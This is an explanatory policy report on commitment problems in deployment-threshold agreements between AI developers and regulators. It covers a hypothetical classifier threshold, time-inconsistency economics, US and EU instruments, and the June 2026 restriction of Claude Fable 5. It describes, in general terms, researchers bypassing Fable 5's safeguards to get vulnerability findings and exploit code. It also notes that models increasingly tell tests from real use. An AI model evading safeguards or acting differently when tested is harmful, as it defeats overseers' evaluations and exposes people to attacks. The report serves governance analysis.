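# Commitment problems in agreements on deployment thresholds between AI developers and regulators

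## What is the commitment problem in agreements on deployment thresholds?

Developers of advanced AI models have begun to agree with governments on what test results a model needs before release and what the developer must keep doing afterward. A commitment problem arises when someone has reason to make a promise now but will later have reason to break it, so others doubt the promise from the start. In these agreements, a developer may fear that the regulator will demand more once the model is on the market, and the regulator may fear that the developer will interpret the terms loosely once they become expensive to meet. Either fear can do harm before anyone breaks a promise. For example, a developer that expects stricter terms later has less reason to spend money on meeting the current ones or to tell the regulator what it knows about the model's weaknesses.

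### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier models by capability and sets no fixed model size or amount of training compute, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances and as people give models new tools and permissions. A threshold that suits this year's models may therefore be a poor fit for next year's.

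A hypothetical company, Halden, has a frontier model called Heron that is good at finding weaknesses in software. This skill can help engineers repair programs or criminals break into them. Halden and a government agency agree on terms for Heron's release.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how well its protections hold. Here, the agency's testers send Heron 1,000 disguised requests for help with an attack on a computer network. A safeguard stops a model from giving dangerous help. Halden's safeguard is a classifier, a smaller program that reads each request and blocks those that look like part of an attack. A deployment threshold is a measured level of capability or safeguard strength that determines whether, or how, the developer may release the model. Halden and the agency set it at 950 blocked requests out of 1,000. A deployment condition is a duty attached to release. If Halden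 releases Heron, it must keep the classifier running and report serious misuse every month.

Few real terms are this exact. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky described their general form, the "if-then commitment": if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays release until they are. His example is a model that could give a malicious novice a "substantial chance" of producing a weapon of mass destruction, and only a note suggests what "substantial" might mean (more than 10 per cent, for instance). Developers put such commitments into frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola,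 Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of several. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 ties its "High" level for cyber capability partly to automated operations against "reasonably hardened targets"; Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 refers to "sufficient uplift" for attacks that add expected harm "at severe scale". Somebody has to decide what "reasonably" and "sufficient" mean in a given case, so an agreement with such terms is what economists call an incomplete contract, one that leaves some cases open.

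### The order of moves

The trouble comes from timing. In the invented case, events run as follows.

1. Agreement: Halden and the agency settle the threshold of 950 and the two conditions.
2. Investment and disclosure: Halden pays for the classifier and lets the agency see things it would otherwise keep secret, including the unreleased model and a list of requests that the classifier tends to miss.
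3. Testing: the classifier blocks 970 requests out of 1,000, so Heron passes.
4. Release: Halden sells access, and customers build products on Heron.
5. New information: a researcher finds a way of wording requests that slips past the classifier, say, or a rival brings out a stronger model, or voters elect a new government.
6. Revision: Halden or the agency seeks different terms.

Agreements in the United States already follow much of this pattern. In May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre that tests frontier AI models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluation before public release and assessment afterwards. Developers frequently give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, a disclosure that can put them at a disadvantage. The centre had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit directives from the commerce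 secretary and the government's AI Action Plan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, those were 2024 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the original terms lasted about two years, and the stated reason for changing them was a change of policy. Terms can also change much faster. In 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release.

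Halden is tempted to get around the threshold when meeting it would delay the release or reduce sales. Suppose the classifier had blocked only 940 requests. Halden could argue that a dozen of the requests had nothing to do with attacks, or that a vague answer from Heron ought to count as a refusal. Such arguments are sometimes right, so a company that needs ten more blocked requests can make them plausibly. The pressure continues after release, since a strict classifier also turns away honest customers and Halden would earn more with a looser one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that companies may sincerely mean to put safety first and still be unable to promise it credibly without outside enforcement, because shareholders can press them to cut corners. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends that early voluntary commitments contain an escape clause in case a developer outside the scheme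 comes close to building a more capable model. The clause is a reasonable precaution, but a developer under pressure could also use it as an excuse.

The agency is tempted to raise the threshold mostly after release. Before release, it needs Halden's cooperation to see the model at all. Afterwards, Halden has spent its money and its customers depend on Heron, so the agency could ask for 990 blocked requests and reasonably expect Halden to comply rather than withdraw the product. If Heron then contributes to a serious attack, people will blame the agency for allowing the release, whereas Halden pays for a stricter classifier. Halden's disclosures also make the demand easier to justify, since its own list of missed requests is the best argument for a higher threshold. *Conditional Recall* (2025) treats disclosure in general as this kind of commitment problem: a party that receives information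 cannot credibly promise not to exploit it, and because others expect this, they invest and trade less beforehand.

### Kydland and Prescott's argument

The standard account of such promises comes from macroeconomics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why a government that always does what is best in the present situation can end up with a poor result. One of its examples is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses stand, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. People would stay away if they knew that the government would never build these defences. But they know it will build them once there are houses to protect, so unless a law forbids building houses there, people move in and the army engineers then build the dams and levees.

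Their other short example, the patent, is closer to a model release. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if everyone may use it freely, so the best policy at that moment is to withdraw the inventor's protection. Inventors who foresaw this would invent less. Here the government would be too harsh after the fact, rather than too generous as in the flood plain example. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when, as in both cases, the policy that was best to announce is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

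Kydland and Prescott put this in a two-period model. Let x₁ and x₂ be the decisions of private people in the two periods, π₁ and π₂ the government's policies, and S the welfare of society, which depends on all four. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on the π₂ that they expect. When the second period arrives, the government chooses π₂ with x₁ already fixed, and its calculation therefore leaves out the term

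(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The factor in front is the effect of the expected later policy on earlier decisions. The bracket is the value of those decisions to society, both directly and through their effect on later ones. Doing what is best at each moment gives the best overall result only if the factor or the bracket is zero. For Heron, π₂ is the threshold that the agency applies after release, and x₁ is what Halden spends and discloses before release. The problem disappears if developers do not adjust their spending to the terms they expect, or if that spending makes no difference to anybody.

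In an invented example, Halden must spend $40 million before releasing Heron and will earn $60 million afterwards if the threshold stays at 950. The public gains $80 million from the use of Heron. Raising the threshold to 990 after release would cost Halden another $30 million and save the public $35 million in damage. An agency that counts everyone's money equally will raise it, because society gains $5 million overall. Halden will comply, because earning $30 million is better than withdrawing Heron and earning nothing. But Halden would then have spent $70 million in total to earn $60 million, so if it expects the higher threshold, it won't release Heron at all. Society then gets nothing, whereas a dependable promise to stay at 950 would have brought $100 million ($20 million for Halden and $80 million for the public). The agency would gladly make that promise, but Halden has no reason to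 believe it, because the agency could still gain $5 million for society by raising the threshold after release.

The agency in these figures is neither greedy nor short-sighted, and it learns nothing new about Heron between the agreement and the revision. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004) explains that, surprisingly, the inconsistency does not come from a conflict of aims between government and citizens or from unforeseen shocks. Real regulators and AI developers do have conflicting aims and face frequent shocks, so their position is harder than the one in the model, but removing both difficulties would not remove the problem. Kydland and Prescott gave a close parallel from their own time. People who wanted to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies argued, correctly, that the tax could not affect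 past decisions. But Kydland and Prescott believed the companies were already holding back from new sources of oil because they expected more such taxes.

The flood plain example has a parallel in AI. An agency may announce that it will order any model off the market if its safeguards fall below the threshold, but then be unwilling to do so once hospitals and banks rely on that model. A developer that expects this leniency has a reason to gather customers quickly.

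Neither the developer nor the regulator has a way to bind itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines committing to a course of action as making it impossible for oneself to back out, or ensuring that one would be worse off for doing so. A commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. By this definition, an actor does not commit itself merely by announcing what it will do.

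### Three problems that resemble it

People often discuss the commitment problem together with three others, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the rest.

It may be that nobody knows whether a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risks in real use. They also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. Better tests would help with this uncertainty, but they would not have helped Halden, whose difficulty arose even though no one doubted what Heron could do.

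A regulator or the public may also be unable to check compliance. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for third parties to verify that a model has crossed a threshold. Verification only shows whether a party is keeping the current terms. Even if an auditor certified that the classifier blocked 970 requests, the agency could still move the threshold to 990 the next day. Verification helps more with the developer's side of the problem, since a developer can more easily interpret the terms loosely when nobody else can see the test.

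In a race between developers, a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, so a common rule can help all of them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a formal model of two firms, one of which builds a general AI model that the other adapts. In some cases, a legal minimum for safety leaves both firms better off than no rule, because each can then rely on the other's effort. A minimum set too low can make safety worse. The model treats regulation as a commitment device and assumes that the rule itself will hold. A developer with no rivals would still have to consider whether the regulator will change the threshold after release.

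### Opportunistic and justified tightening

Later tightening means making a threshold or condition stricter for a model that has already met the earlier one. It is justified when new evidence shows a danger that would have led both parties to write a stricter term at the start if they had known about it. It is opportunistic when the regulator wanted the stricter term all along and can now get it only because the developer has already invested. If a researcher's new wording gets 300 of 1,000 requests past Heron's classifier, a demand for repairs is justified. If nothing has changed except that Halden can no longer recover its $40 million, the same demand is opportunistic. This is true even if the officials making it are public-spirited, and Kydland and Prescott noted that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for the problem to arise. Many real cases will be mixed, such as when the evidence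 supports a threshold of 965 but the agency asks for 990.

A promise never to change the terms would be a bad one for AI, because many of today's evaluations and protections could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning, as the Carnegie Endowment primer warns. A commitment can allow for this by naming in advance the events that will change its terms. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* argues that an economic policy can prescribe different responses to different circumstances and still be a rule, as long as the policymaker fixes the responses beforehand. Halden and the agency, for example, could have agreed at the outset that the threshold would rise to 990 if anyone demonstrated an attack that beat the classifier in more than one in ten tries.

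*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) asks which policies need no commitment at all. In its model, a regulator and an AI firm both learn about a technology's dangers, partly by scaling it up and partly by waiting. A plan can fail because the firm slows down or presses on to influence the later rule, because the regulator later excludes possibilities that the rule was meant to guard against, or because the regulator loses the incentive to follow through as the technology grows. A cap on the pace of scaling that changes with the evidence avoids all three problems. Among the policies that guarantee the best worst-case result whatever the firm knows or wants, it is the only one that the regulator never has reason to replace. This is encouraging for adaptive rules, but the firm in the model chooses only how fast to scale. It makes no separate investment in safeguards that a lower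 cap could make worthless, and that kind of investment caused the problem in Halden's case.

Rules that depend on evidence also require someone to establish that the evidence exists, and outsiders are badly placed to do so. Canzoneri (1984), in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*, studied the same difficulty with central banks. When the money supply grows faster than the target, the US Federal Reserve may explain that people want to hold more money and that supplying it keeps prices stable. Critics may reply that the Fed is accepting inflation to raise employment. Canzoneri observes that the public cannot settle the dispute because the Fed's forecast of the demand for money is private information.

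An agency that tightens the terms for a released model may be unable to publish its evidence, because the evidence comes from classified tests or contains a developer's trade secrets, or because a full description of the flaw might amount to instructions for exploiting it. Other developers see only that the threshold moved from 950 to 990 and that the agency's statement mentions safety. They would see the same if the agency had no new evidence. Outsiders have the same difficulty judging a developer's claim that a test was faulty and that its model passes the corrected version.

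Sometimes outsiders cannot even read the original terms. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) lists as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. A developer without access to the terms would have trouble telling whether a new demand on a competitor changed the agreement or had been part of it from the start.

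## What do current agreements and laws say about changing the terms?

None of the public documents that govern frontier models in the European Union, or at federal level in the United States, promises that a threshold will stay fixed for a model that has met it. The American documents mostly settle who may examine a model and when, and leave open what follows from the result. The EU's AI Act has a public threshold and a procedure for changing it, but nothing in that procedure exempts models already on the market. (State laws in the US mostly hold developers to frameworks that the developers write themselves.)

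### The CAISI testing agreements

The oldest American agreements are CAISI's with Anthropic and OpenAI, which date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Like the three that followed in May 2026, they now provide for testing before and after release. The centre's May 2026 press release describes the agreements but does not include their text. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Staff from other parts of government may take part in the testing, some of which can happen in classified settings.

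The release mentions no passing score and no consequence for a model that does badly. In the invented case of Halden and its model Heron, the agency could send its 1,000 disguised requests and count how many the classifier blocks, but it and Halden would have no agreement that blocking 950 is enough. Halden could apparently release Heron even after a poor result, and a good result would not assure it that CAISI or another agency would not intervene.

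CAISI drafted the agreements with the "flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". Some flexibility is necessary because a fixed set of tests would soon be too easy or would miss new kinds of attack. But the release does not specify whether CAISI can change the tests without the developer's consent. The 2024 agreements were also renegotiated because of a change in policy, so a developer that signs today should expect revisions for political as well as technical reasons.

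Outsiders have few ways to notice such revisions. By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), so other developers can no longer compare its reports over time to see whether its tests have become stricter.

### Executive Order 14409

The president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days for two tasks.

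The first was to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. The word "maintain" suggests that the agencies will keep revising the process. The order doesn't require the agencies to consult developers about a new threshold, announce it, or exempt released models that fell below the old one. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

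This threshold determines only which models come under the scheme. Heron's skill at finding weaknesses in software might make it a covered model, but the order sets no standard for judging whether its classifier is good enough for release.

The agencies' second task was to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The partners receive the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, possibly well before the public release. The order does not specify what happens after the 30 days, nor does it commit the government to reach a verdict within that time or to keep to any verdict it reaches.

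The order does require "appropriate" protection for what developers hand over, including rules on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure. This is the closest the order comes to a government promise, and it addresses the legitimate worry that a rival might learn a developer's secrets. But a nondisclosure rule would not stop the agency from citing Halden's own list of missed requests when it demands a higher threshold. A rule on use might, but the order leaves the content of that rule to the agencies.

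The order also provides that nothing in section 3 may be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials may derive from that section, so it is not a promise to leave models alone. Section 5 preserves any authority agencies have under other laws. Under the same section, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a developer that relied on the order and then faced new demands could not sue on that basis. The same president or a later one could also replace the order.

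Commentators disagree about how much the disclaimer matters. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have set up a licensing scheme without authority from Congress anyway, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June, argues that the order established involuntary preapproval in practice. Its evidence is that the government had revoked public access to Claude Fable 5 and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) likewise calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

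Both sides could be right, because Just Security discusses what the order authorises, while the Foundation for American Innovation discusses what the government can get a developer to do by other means. A developer deciding how much to invest in a release has to consider every means the government has, so the disclaimer gives it limited reassurance. The GPT-5.6 example is the weaker of the two, however, since a company may agree to a request for its own reasons.

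On the day of the order, OpenAI called for a binding national framework with mandatory testing by CAISI before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI was motivated by both safety concerns and business interest, because compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies. A statute would also appeal to any developer that fears sudden changes, because Congress usually takes longer to amend a law than a president takes to sign an order.

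### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House reviewed it with industry on 4 August but planned to give the details only to participating companies, and companies without an invitation learned nothing of its contents (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). According to Conner, one question still open in mid-October was whether a developer in the scheme may also share its model with foreign governments, which matters to any company that also has its models tested in Britain.

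What outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources, who told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". People can use a closed model only through the developer's own service or its partners, whereas anyone can download and run an open model. According to one description that Axios quoted, the government was in effect telling companies in September that they know when they are making a frontier model.

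Only one reported term deals with models after release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models once they are released. Open models already fall outside the framework, and the government could use other tools against them. No term has been publicly reported on what may happen after the release of a closed model such as Heron.

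A developer inside the process can read the framework, though it may still not know the classified threshold. But secrecy makes the terms less useful even to this developer. Suppose the framework allows the agency to demand a stricter classifier only when there is evidence of a new attack, and the agency demands one from Halden without such evidence. Halden would know that the agency had gone beyond the terms, but its customers, its investors and other developers would not, so the agency would lose little credibility with them. If the framework were public, they could see the breach too, and the prospect of embarrassment would give the agency a reason to keep to the terms.

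The agency is also worse off, because even if it has evidence of a new attack and acts exactly as the framework allows, it cannot point to a public text to show that it followed the rules. Other developers may conclude that it changes its terms at will, and may cooperate less the next time it asks.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that the government may have to withhold parts of it for national security, but ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argue that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. That seems right for a small company whose next model may be its first at the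 frontier, because it must decide how much to spend on safeguards before it knows whether the scheme will apply to it.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests. Publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models to do well on the exact questions. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes a compromise in which the tests stay classified but officials publish a measure of computing power or capability that developers can use to check whether the scheme covers their models. To rely on the framework, a developer also needs to know who may change the terms, how much notice it will get, and whether a change applies to models already released. The government could publish these rules without revealing any test questions.

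### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the president signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company commits to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the arrangement. Although the president also signed, all four commitments fall on the companies, and none limits what the government may later demand.

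The accord contains no threshold. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could confirm that Halden's classifier blocks 900 out of 1,000 requests, as designed, without judging whether 900 is enough. The signatories will meet regularly to establish standards, so for now they can fill this gap among themselves.

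They may not keep that freedom. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and a company that builds its controls now cannot tell whether they would satisfy a later law. Work on such laws is under way. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to widen incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build new models.

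Meanwhile, the government and the companies have begun to add detail to the accord. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a December meeting, the signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They had signed the accord about two months before settling this timetable. Some had already begun to invest. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators in November and linked them to its commitments under the accord. Depending on what each evaluation needs, the evaluators may see source code and training data and talk with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, so OpenAI may disclose a good deal before the accord's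 minimum standards are due.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law with a public threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, including by simulated attacks, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep the model secure. In the terms used here, the threshold triggers deployment conditions, and the developer does not need a permit before release.

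The European Commission, the EU's executive, must amend this threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Article 51 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that may require a change. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, a rule adopted under a power granted by the legislature. Article 97 requires it to consult experts from the member states first. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, then has three months to object, and can extend this by another three. Either may also revoke the power. A developer would therefore have months of notice before a change, more than any of the American documents guarantees.

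The change could still apply to a model already on sale. Suppose Halden trained Heron with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold at the time, and the Commission later lowered the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴. Heron would then be above the threshold. Article 51 makes no exception for existing models, although the Commission could write a transition period into its delegated act.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. One criterion in Annex XIII is the model's reach, and the law presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users there. So a developer may face stricter duties partly because its model has sold well, when withdrawing the model would cost the developer most. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but Article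 52 requires it to give new reasons.

Under Article 111, a developer that put a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. This exemption is temporary, and there is no equivalent for later changes to the threshold. Even so, Article 111 shows that a legislature can impose new duties on released products with long notice. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so these developers had three years to prepare.

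Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have a right to a hearing before a decision, except in urgent cases.

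Article 93 probably comes closest to a mutual commitment of any provision in these documents. Before requiring measures, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer of a systemic-risk model. If the developer offers to take steps against a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Halden might, for example, commit to keeping its classifier at 970 and receive such a declaration in return. But Halden could not obtain one in advance simply by passing a test, because the procedure is part of enforcement. Article 93 also does not specify which later events would allow the Commission to reopen the matter, and the declaration would not stop the Commission from amending the general threshold.

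The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers details on how to comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter write their own frameworks, in which they define risk levels and decide which are acceptable. Under Article 56, the Commission's AI Office encourages reviews of such codes, and under Article 55, developers may rely on them only until a harmonised European standard is published. Companies that sign therefore know that other rules will replace the Code, but not when or what those rules will contain. Relying on the Code in the meantime brings them a modest benefit, because the Commission must take commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

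### What the parties have agreed

| Instrument | Who promises what | Who may change it | Models already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Developers give access; CAISI tests | The parties have renegotiated before; exact rules not public | CAISI may continue to assess them |
| Executive Order 14409 | Agencies offer a voluntary scheme; no enforceable rights | The president; the NSA director determines the threshold | No terms |
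| Framework of August 2026 | Not public | Not public | Reportedly no restriction on open models; nothing known about closed ones |
| White House accord | Companies maintain controls, audits and board oversight | The signatories; Congress could legislate | Monitoring continues during deployment |
| EU AI Act | Developers above the threshold owe legal duties | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects; the legislature | A new threshold can apply to them; models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
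| EU Code of Practice | Signatories follow their own risk frameworks | Reviews with the AI Office; a European standard will supersede it | Signatories continue to monitor them |

In the United States, developers and the government have agreed on a procedure. The developer shows its model early, the government tests it and protects the developer's secrets, and the two sides discuss the findings. This helps because flaws are easier to fix before release than after. But no public text gives a developer permission to keep a model on the market if it tests well, and the $40 million Halden spent on safeguards was worthwhile only if the threshold stayed at 950. The unpublished framework might include such permission, but only companies that have read it could take that into account when deciding what to spend.

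A developer in the EU cannot rely on the rules staying the same, but it can expect a known procedure for changing them and some notice, and it can go to court if the Commission departs from the law.

A government that tightened the terms for a released model would therefore not break any promise in these public documents. It might still exceed its legal powers, and the developer might feel cheated if officials had seen the test results and raised no objection before the release.

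## What happened when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 after its release?

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, which its own testers had helped to examine before release. Anthropic released Fable 5 and its sister model, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, a week after the president signed Executive Order 14409. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreign nationals use either model. Anthropic shut both down worldwide, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier.

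Much of the public record comes from Anthropic, especially on what the testers found and how serious the reported flaw was, and the company had a strong interest in showing that its model was safe. The government has made little evidence public, and most of the officials who explained the decision to reporters did so anonymously.

### Testing and release

Anthropic had long described its Mythos models as too dangerous for general release, because they are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. From April it gave the first of them only to selected organisations, under a programme called Glasswing, and the choice of organisations caused friction. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the government approved a list of 111 organisations, after which Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications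 firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request, but the National Security Agency was reportedly already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Fable 5 was meant to make the same underlying model safe for everyone. Its classifiers blocked requests for help with cyberattacks and many other requests that were probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break these safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks. Anthropic says it warned at launch that narrower techniques would get through and that somebody would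 probably find a universal one eventually.

It is unclear what the government said about the release beforehand. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. Two days later, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic went further and said the government had explicitly approved the release. However, FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who say the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the executive order.

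On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.

### The events of 11 and 12 June

On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already informed Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the finding in general terms: the researchers got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

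The two sides give different accounts of the next day. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote publicly that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports Sacks's claim that the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly". A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. Another person close to the company told FOX Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

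These accounts conflict less than they seem to. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the safeguards in three calls with senior officials and argued that the bypass was narrow. Fable 5 stayed online in the meantime. Officials who wanted it taken down at once could easily see this as a refusal, while Anthropic could see it as a discussion of the evidence. If the 90-minute deadline is accurate, fixing the model instead of withdrawing it was not a realistic option, because nobody could train and test a new classifier in that time.

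The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

### The export-control letter

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter gave no reason for the restriction and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

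Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal grounds cited in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. Yet the letter covered foreign nationals of every country, wherever they were. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, a "deemed export". The restriction therefore reached foreign users in California and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans, whom the restriction did not cover.

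It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts as an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question never receives the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or its source code, and the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model by collecting enough of its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay describes the legal basis as novel and uncertain, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

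The letter did not contradict the executive order's disclaimer about licensing, because Commerce relied on export control law rather than the order. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model, so Anthropic had no precedent from which to anticipate it.

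The procedure was also quick. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters, unlike export licences, do not need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026). This makes them useful in an emergency, but it also means that fewer people have to agree before the government changes a developer's terms.

### The return of the models

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, and to foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that talks with Anthropic had produced "significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to alter the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances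 change". He did not specify which circumstances, so Anthropic could not tell from the letter what might bring the restrictions back.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of US organisations, and Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on wider access. Lutnick wrote in a public post, quoted in Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" suggests that the release needed permission, although developers take part voluntarily under an executive order.

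Anthropic announced the following changes between 9 June and 1 July:

- It trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.
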